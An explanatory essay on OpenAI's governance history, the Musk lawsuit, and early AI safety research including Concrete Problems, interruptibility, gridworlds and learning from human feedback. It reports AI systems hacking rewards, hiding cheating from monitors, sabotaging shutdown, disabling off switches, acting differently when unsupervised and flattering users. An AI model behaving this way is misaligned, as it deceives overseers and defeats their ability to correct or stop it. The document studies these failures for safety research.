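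Musk's lawyers later emphasised Brockman's private notes from November 2017. One line reads "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and Brockman added that saying so would be a lie if they converted three months later. OpenAI published more of the entry in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Brockman was explaining why he would not give Musk that commitment. The longer text supports this reading, but it also includes a line that is harder for OpenAI to explain, in which Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit.

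### The Charter of April 2018

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of its principles. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", then lists OpenAI's commitments under four headings.

**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary duty was to humanity and that it would try to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and backers. OpenAI itself decided what counted as undue, and outsiders who thought it had broken the promise had no procedure for getting a ruling.

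In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

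OpenAI's promise to join a rival that was ahead makes sense as a way to reduce the pressure to race. A laboratory with a slight lead has a reason to skip safety tests if a pause would let its rivals overtake it. If it can count on the nearest rival to join it instead, it can take its time. But the leader has to be able to rely on the promise, which depends on three conditions that people could argue about indefinitely: whether the leader's project is value-aligned, whether it is safety-conscious, and how close it is to AGI. The charter names no one to decide, so OpenAI would have had to judge whether a competitor met these conditions at the moment when OpenAI had the most to lose by conceding.

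In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to trigger the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned project that came close to AGI first. But seven months before the Charter appeared, Brockman and Sutskever had written that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. They were unlikely to call his laboratory value-aligned, so the promise probably did not cover it.

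Even so, there is evidence that OpenAI meant the clause sincerely. In a private email in January 2018, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race, and that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies. A year later, OpenAI said publicly that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the clause.

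In April 2026 Altman published new principles that omitted the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later, so the company had not formally withdrawn it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That wording could cover a joint pause, but it specifies no trigger for one and does not commit OpenAI to giving up the lead.

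OpenAI argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough on their own, so it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. This is in tension with its promise to stop competing, because a laboratory that believes it must lead to do any good will find it hard to decide that someone else should lead. The same people had to apply both commitments.

Under the charter's "cooperative orientation" principle, OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. It also expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. The founders had already discussed this in January 2016, when Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly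 because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI also judges when a safety concern is serious enough to justify secrecy. It first did so prominently with its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Secrecy protects a commercial lead just as well as it protects the public, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason is at work. Openness can also serve either purpose. Willison (2026) reproduces a trial exhibit from October 2022 in which Altman proposed that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3, its 2020 language model, that people could run on their own computers. He told the board that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Such a release would have been a public good in the Charter's sense, but the motive was hardly cooperative.

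### A company with a limit on its profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. OpenAI (2019) said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form balanced that need against its mission. It called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any returns above that belonged to the non-profit.

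An investor who put in $10 million could keep at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, but if it earned $3 billion, the $2 billion above the cap would go to the non-profit.

So the cap on returns made no difference unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, though its founders thought AGI might make that happen. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the cap also served safety, because it removed the incentive to chase unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic. But it removed that incentive only for returns above the cap. An investor whose $10 million had grown to $200 million was still below it, and had the same reason as any other investor to want the next product out quickly.

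OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that traced the terms, OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and Altman said in 2021 that the caps had fallen to single-digit multiples. At a cap of five times the investment, the same $10 million could return at most $50 million.

The rules about control probably mattered more than the cap:

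- The non-profit's board controlled the company.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came before their financial interests. The paperwork opened with a large purple box to that effect, and a 2018 draft advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

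These rules dealt with the weakness that had defeated DeepMind's founders, because they put the body responsible for the mission above the investors. But the board still had to judge its own case, and the rules did not address directors who held no shares but whose careers, reputations or friendships were tied to the company's success.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology, but only technology short of AGI, and that its investment was separate from the round in which returns were capped at 100 times. Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI could refuse to license any technology if licensing it went against the mission. OpenAI later said that its board would determine when it had reached AGI. This gave the directors considerable power over Microsoft, because such a finding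 would put the new technology outside the licence. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such finding. This was one of the few cases in which OpenAI gave outsiders such a judgement to make.

### Did safety research need the capital?

OpenAI argues that the best safety research requires working with the most capable models, which cost billions of dollars to build. It concludes that a laboratory that wants AGI to go well has to raise billions, which is more than donors will give.

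The first step, that OpenAI needed far more money, is hard to dispute because Musk agreed with it. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He thought that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside DeepMind. When he later sued, he objected to how OpenAI had raised the money.

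The second step is weaker. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and some problems surely cannot be studied in small ones. This shows that safety researchers need access to capable models, but not that their employer has to build them. Another laboratory could grant access, though in 2019 OpenAI had no guarantee that Google would.

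Critics also object that OpenAI's money sped up the race its Charter warned about. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, raised a related concern in January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI might make things worse if it kept publishing its research but could not seriously compete, because Google could copy the advances and apply them at scale. He favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla and warned that outside investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong directions.

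OpenAI did have some choice about how far to go. Zilis told Musk in September 2017 that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist on OpenAI's board, was annoyed by the move towards a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. This account is second-hand, and no donor was likely to give billions a year, but the extra money could have paid for a smaller laboratory that studied safety and left others to build the most advanced systems. The founders had ruled that out because they believed that whoever built AGI first would decide how people used it. If they were right, raising the capital was reasonable, but the same belief gave every competitor a reason to hurry.

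### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors on the non-profit's board (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever) used the board's power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

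Legally, the structure worked as its designers intended. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined.

Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and he turned out to be right. The directors controlled a legal entity, but its value lay in people who could resign and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. They would not have had that reason under the June 2015 design, which did not tie researchers' pay to what they built.

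The crisis is an imperfect test of the safeguard, however. The directors did not give a full public explanation at the time, and a board that had explained itself might have kept more of the staff. The dispute was also not about one dangerous model. *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses at the 2026 trial who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. But a board that is supposed to judge when AGI is safe depends on what the chief executive tells it, so directors who doubt his candour have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them.

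### What the foundation kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, the form that Mustafa Suleyman had chosen for Inflection AI. The non-profit would hold shares but would no longer control the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI has its legal home, and California, where it has its offices, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control after all. The restructuring went through in October, on terms the two attorneys general had negotiated:

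- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk rules would permit it.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

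This is firmer than the Charter in one important way, because OpenAI has now made some of its promises to public officials with legal powers. The committee's power to halt a release also resembles the "second key" of 2015. The committee's independence is more doubtful. When the restructuring took effect, all the foundation's directors except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, and a foundation can hardly act as a check on a company if the same people run both. Directors may also be reluctant to halt a major release after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

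OpenAI removed the profit caps. In place of its right to everything above them, the foundation received about a quarter of the shares, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If *C* is the total that all investors and employees could receive under their caps, and *V* is the total the company eventually pays out, the old terms would have given the foundation nothing until *V* passed *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. A quarter share gives it *V*/4 from the start. The two are equal when *V* is four-thirds of *C*.

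The value of *C* is not public, but suppose it was $300 billion. At a payout of $400 billion, the non-profit gets $100 billion either way. At $200 billion, it gets nothing under the caps and $50 billion from its shares. At $2 trillion, it gets $1.7 trillion under the caps and $500 billion from its shares, leaving aside its right to more shares and any dilution by new investors. The shares therefore leave the non-profit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse off if AGI produces more wealth than any company has earned before, which is the case the founders designed the cap for.

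### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning a laboratory he had funded as a charity into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and started selling the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself, had objected only when he could not control it, and now owned a competitor. Witnesses also denied that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Its chief futurist testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to safety (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

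On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gulf News gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's finding was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding. Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the ruling let people loot a charity if they could keep it quiet for a few years.

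As Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted, the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Nor did they decide whether those promises had ever created a trust that a donor could enforce. Musk was poorly placed to raise these questions, since he had proposed a for-profit structure in 2015 and registered a public benefit corporation for OpenAI in 2017. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and the verdict leaves their agreements with OpenAI in place.

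## What technical safety research did the laboratories start?

The first sizeable grants for the research requested in the open letter of January 2015 came that summer. On 1 July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from almost 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk's donation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 to the round, which the institute had first expected to total about $6 million.

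The projects covered law, policy and economics as well as computer science. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentions work on inferring people's preferences from their body language, on systems that can explain their decisions, and on keeping robotic weapons under human control. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a policy research centre. AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller gift would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The average grant was about $190,000, enough to support one or two doctoral students but not a laboratory.

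By 2016, a few researchers at the companies were working on safety, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah at Google Brain, Google's main AI laboratory besides DeepMind. Amodei moved to OpenAI that year and led its safety team, which Paul Christiano joined from Berkeley. DeepMind also built a safety team, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg co-wrote two of the papers described below. These groups were small and worked with each other. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper in June 2017.

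Most of the early work was on reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer chooses what earns reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss accidents without discussing superintelligence, which they thought often led to needless speculation. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

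- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the dirt. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that the robot should leave alone.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Its owners could tell it which is which, but they don't have time to answer a question about every object.
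- Safe exploration: the robot has to experiment to find good ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it may not notice the difference.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. In the oversight problem, the designer can recognise good results, but checking them often enough is impractical. The last two problems can arise even with the right objective, because the robot is still learning or has learned from the wrong examples.

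Amodei and colleagues also considered possible remedies and explained why the obvious ones fail. A penalty for any change to the room would make the robot resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Another idea was to penalise the robot for gaining influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, not how much is at stake, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, the same as a light switch.

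"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested several remedies for reward hacking. One was the "trip wire", a weakness that designers deliberately leave in the system and monitor, so that they can stop an agent that exploits it. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and misbehave in less obvious ways. Another suggestion was to cap the reward, which would discourage extreme gambles but would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

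A developer in 2016 could use the paper as a checklist and a source of experiments, but it offered few ready-to-use methods. Its larger effect was to make safety a subject that machine-learning researchers could work on without first agreeing about superintelligence. Andrew Ng had objected that no productive work was possible yet, and the paper answered him well, at least for the kinds of systems that already existed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called it a landmark and reported some progress on side effects. The progress came from treating the stated reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wants, so that the agent is cautious in situations the evidence doesn't cover.

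Reward hacking has become the most familiar of the five problems to developers. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that some models it was training to write software had found ways to make the tests pass without solving the task. When OpenAI penalised a model for planning such tricks in its written reasoning, the model often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Amodei and colleagues had predicted a similar failure for trip wires. Impact penalties, which they had discussed over several pages, never became a standard part of training.

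### The "big red button"

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a conference paper of June 2016 by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, examined how to stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or prevent interruptions. Fitting a switch to a robot is easy, but an agent that loses reward whenever somebody presses the switch may learn to avoid the places where that happens, or to disable the switch. Newspapers missed this problem and reported that Google was building a big red button, or kill switch, for dangerous AI.

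"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns reduce the robot's reward for going outside, so it learns to stay indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption by three things: a rule *I* for when one should start (the operator presses the button, say), a substitute policy that the agent then follows, and a probability θ that the agent obeys when the rule applies. If π(*a*|*h*) is the probability that the agent would choose action *a* after a history *h*, its actual behaviour is

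INT(π)(*a*|*h*) = θ *I*(*h*) π_INT(*a*|*h*) + (1 − θ *I*(*h*)) π(*a*|*h*)

where π_INT is the substitute policy. The interruption changes the agent's own behaviour and leaves the world around it as it was.

A policy is safely interruptible if θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, can rise towards 1 over time while the agent still learns to act as well as possible in a world without interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt the agent and any substitute policy it follows when interrupted. The agent should behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to disable or press the interruption button.

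Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimating the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, in which the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, Q-learning updates the table like this:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, ·)]

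Sarsa uses almost the same rule:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The two rules differ only in the last term, where Q-learning uses the value of the *best* action in the new state and Sarsa uses the value of *a*′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it to.

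An example adapted from one of theirs shows why this matters. Indoors, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 and stay inside, or go out for a reward of 1. Outside, it can carry a box in for a reward of 1, or stop work and come in for a reward of 0. If γ is 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before. Repeatedly going out and carrying a box in is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Sorting forever is worth 1.8, so the robot should go out.

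Suppose the robot has already learned the correct values. Going out and carrying once outside are each worth 2. Sorting for one step before going out is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, and stopping outside is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Then it starts to rain, and the operator makes the robot stop on half of the trips.

- With Q-learning, each trip still gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 as the new estimate for going out, because carrying is still the best action outside, whether or not the robot was free to choose it. The robot keeps going out.
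- With Sarsa, a dry trip gives 2 but a wet one gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, for an average of 1.75. This is less than the 1.9 for sorting, so the robot begins to stay indoors. If learning continues, the values settle at 1.8 for sorting and 1.7 for going out.

A simple change fixes Sarsa. When the operator interrupts, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The estimate for a wet trip then goes back to 2.

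The proof for both methods has demanding assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, so it can never make a mistake that it cannot undo. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking learning rates. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers got the reward right, whereas Stuart Russell worried that designers would get it wrong. The button can't work every time at first, because constant interruption would keep the agent from exploring. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the agent ignores a press with probability *c*/log *t* after *t* steps. If *c* is 1, that is still about one press in 14 after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows learning.

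They extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligence must resist shutdown. No real computer could run this agent. More importantly, the proof depends on treating interruptions as something outside the world the agent is learning about. The theorem does not cover a system that knows it runs on a machine with an off switch and could predict the use of the switch like any other event. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called the work a new angle of attack on corrigibility, which seems about right.

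In 2016 a developer who used Sarsa could apply the fix by changing one line of code. The fix is less useful for today's language models, because companies train them largely with policy-search methods, a family for which Orseau and Armstrong left the question open. Researchers now mostly test for the problem instead of proving its absence. In May 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked on mathematics problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. The setting was artificial, and one plausible explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks more than for following instructions. If so, the model learned to avoid interruption in roughly the way the 2016 fix was meant to prevent.

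### Eight problems on a grid

By late 2017 DeepMind's team had turned several of these problems into small computer games that anyone could download. The games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) take place on grids of at most ten by ten cells, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. In several games, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step.

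The important design choice was to score each agent twice. The agent sees an ordinary reward, *R*, while a hidden score, *R**, measures what the researchers actually want. In the side-effects game, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent earns 45 points if it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box is stuck for good, and 43 if it takes a longer route and pushes the box sideways. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box stuck in a corner, so the short route gets 35 and the long one still gets 43.

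Leike and colleagues tested two of the best learning methods of the time, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is a more complex version of Q-learning. A2C adjusts its policy directly and, like Sarsa, learns from the actions it actually takes. They trained each method on every game 20 times, for a million steps each time, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

| Problem | The game | What the agents learned |
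|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | An off switch halts the agent half the time, and a button disables the switch | A2C uses the button; Rainbow does not |
| Side effects | The short route traps a box in a corner | Both ignore whether they can move the box back |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is there | Both take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
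| Reward gaming | A boat scores for crossing arrows, not for finishing laps; in a second game, a bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato plant look watered | Both go back and forth instead of racing, and both choose the bucket |
| Self-modification | A flask of whisky gives 5 points, then makes most of the agent's moves random | Rainbow drinks it; a version with Sarsa's update rule avoids it |
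| Distributional shift | After training, the bridge over a lake of lava moves by one cell | Both fail, with average scores of −72.5 (Rainbow) and −78.5 (A2C) |
| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance puts the reward in one of two boxes | A2C does almost as well as possible; Rainbow ends up doing badly against the enemy |
| Safe exploration | A robot must cross an island without ever touching water | Both solve it, after entering the water more than 100 times |

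The off-switch game tested Orseau and Armstrong's theory. An agent that ignores the button finishes with 42 points if it is not interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −29. Walking to the button first, which disables the switch, guarantees 38. A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts. The prediction held only after the team changed Rainbow's code so that it learned from the move the interruption forced on it rather than the move it had chosen.

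The ranking was reversed in the whisky game, and no single learning rule was safe in both games. Q-learning assumes that the agent will act perfectly from now on. This assumption makes the agent indifferent to interruptions, but it also leaves out the mistakes the agent will make once drunk.

One objection is that four of the eight problems are unfair because the agent cannot see the score by which the researchers judge it. It cannot tell, for example, that they consider using the bucket to be cheating. Leike and colleagues accepted that the failures were to be expected, because nobody had designed these methods to handle such problems. They answered that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward, and that an agent has an incentive to become more robust but none to correct a faulty reward. They concluded that research on faulty rewards should probably come first.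 I find nothing in the results that contradicts this, but they do not prove it, because the team built the faults into the problems.

The games gave developers a free and quick first check. An algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave well in a factory. But Leike and colleagues warned that passing a test suite never shows that an algorithm has no problems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still listed the gridworlds among the field's benchmarks, next to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must avoid hazards.

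Researchers have since adapted the games for language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the grids as text and tells the models only their position and available moves, partly because a model may have read about the original games during training. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the games to study whether agents can learn from experience what is dangerous, and adds versions set in office tasks such as moving a database or handling support tickets.

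### Learning a goal from people's choices

If designers cannot write down what they want, perhaps they can recognise it when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this idea. Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings, but only on much simpler tasks. Three processes run at the same time:

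1. The agent acts, and learns to maximise the reward that a second neural network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the choices made so far.

The reward model never receives a score from anyone, so it has to infer one from the choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it predicts for two clips, the method takes the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to be

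*P*(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is about 73%. Each choice people made adds a penalty of −log *P*, and training minimises the sum of these penalties. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, and the larger penalty pushes the predicted totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

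The method needed little human time. Contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds to judge each pair, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The agents received feedback on less than 1% of what they did. For the Atari games, the team estimated that computing cost about $25 per run and that 5,000 human judgements cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

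On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human judgements performed nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 judgements the agents learned a good deal in most of them. In the driving game Enduro, they beat an agent trained on the real score because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. They never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare with, in under an hour and with 900 judgements.

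Each curve based on real human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the clips for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks, which weakens the results. But the method clearly worked, and a developer in 2017 could use it immediately for any task where people can tell good behaviour from bad by watching.

The method also failed in one experiment where people judged clips only at the start of training, because the reward model learned just part of the goal. An agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep judging clips while the agent learns. When OpenAI announced the work, it described another failure, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding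 it.

### How the method became standard, and its limits

In September 2019 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-2, using passages of text in place of clips and keeping the same formula. One night, while the researchers slept, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so by morning the model was producing nothing else. Another model, trained to summarise articles, learned mostly to copy sentences from them, because raters had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

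The commercial breakthrough came with InstructGPT in early 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and people preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's, even when the new model was more than a hundred times smaller. OpenAI trained ChatGPT similarly later that year, and other developers followed. The technique is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many companies use variants in which another AI model does some of the judging or the language model learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Since 2024 they have also relied heavily on rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

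The method's main limits follow from the formula, which allows for raters' random mistakes but not for raters who are wrong in the same direction. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, but shared ones do not. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, noted that the standard approach does not model such bias, which could lead to poor inferences about what people want. If raters tend to like flattery, the reward model will learn to score flattery highly, and more data will reinforce the error.

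Researchers at Anthropic reported in October 2023 that leading chatbots often told users what they wanted to hear, and that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too agreeable. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

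This kind of training also depends on people being able to check what the model does. A rater can judge a backflip in two seconds, but not whether ten thousand lines of code are secure. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that when people had only a few minutes to judge answers to difficult questions, the training made a model better at convincing them without making it more accurate. The robot hand in front of the camera in 2017 was an earlier example of the same oversight problem, which *Concrete Problems* had described.

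Some critics complain instead that safety researchers made language models pleasant enough to sell and so sped up the race that worried those researchers. Christiano argued in January 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI was probably small, because companies would soon have found similar methods anyway. That is plausible, since the idea was simple and the older research was public. But it also means that companies had strong commercial reasons to adopt the early safety teams' most widely used method, and no such reason to adopt others, such as penalties for side effects.

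## What did company principles and ethics boards commit firms to?

Only a handful of laboratories had technical safety teams in the 2010s. Large technology companies more often published AI principles or appointed people to advise on their AI work. In *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, written for the Associated Press in April 2019, O'Brien and Lerman found it hard to name a well-known technology company that had done nothing of the kind. Microsoft had published principles and a short book, and Salesforce employed an "architect" of ethical AI practice. O'Brien and Lerman traced these moves to concern about racial and gender bias in face recognition and other systems, lost jobs, and the use of AI by police and armies, and nobody in their article mentioned machines escaping human control.

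### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study good practice, explain AI to the public and provide a forum for companies and their critics. Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Yann LeCun represented Facebook (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*). All three had signed the open letter of January 2015. Outsiders soon joined the board, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union.

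Members agreed to eight tenets. Among other things, they would try to make AI benefit as many people as possible, protect privacy, keep systems understandable, and oppose uses that violate international conventions or human rights. One clause, on keeping AI robust and within secure constraints, was similar to the open letter. In many of the tenets, members promised effort ("seek", "strive", "work to") rather than results, which made the tenets hard to break.

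The Partnership on AI mostly worked on present harms, although its founders came from the circle that had responded to the warnings about advanced AI. *Progress Through Partnership*, the organisation's timeline of its first ten years, lists 2018 working groups on fairness and accountability, jobs and the economy, social effects, and "safety-critical" AI. The last covered uses such as medicine and transport, where an error can injure someone.

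The Partnership could not inspect a member's systems, delay a product or fine anybody, and the founding companies provided its early funding. It could only write guidance, which some members used. In 2022, DeepMind adopted its recommendations on the treatment of workers who label data, and Meta cited its norms on publishing research when it released a large language model. In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and TikTok, reported on how they had applied its framework for AI-generated media. These examples come from the Partnership's own account, and they do not show that a company would follow a norm that cost it money.

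Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. The Partnership plans to publish an annual report in its second decade on whether companies' actions produce results. The report will draw on a public tracker, but organisations will decide what to submit to it.

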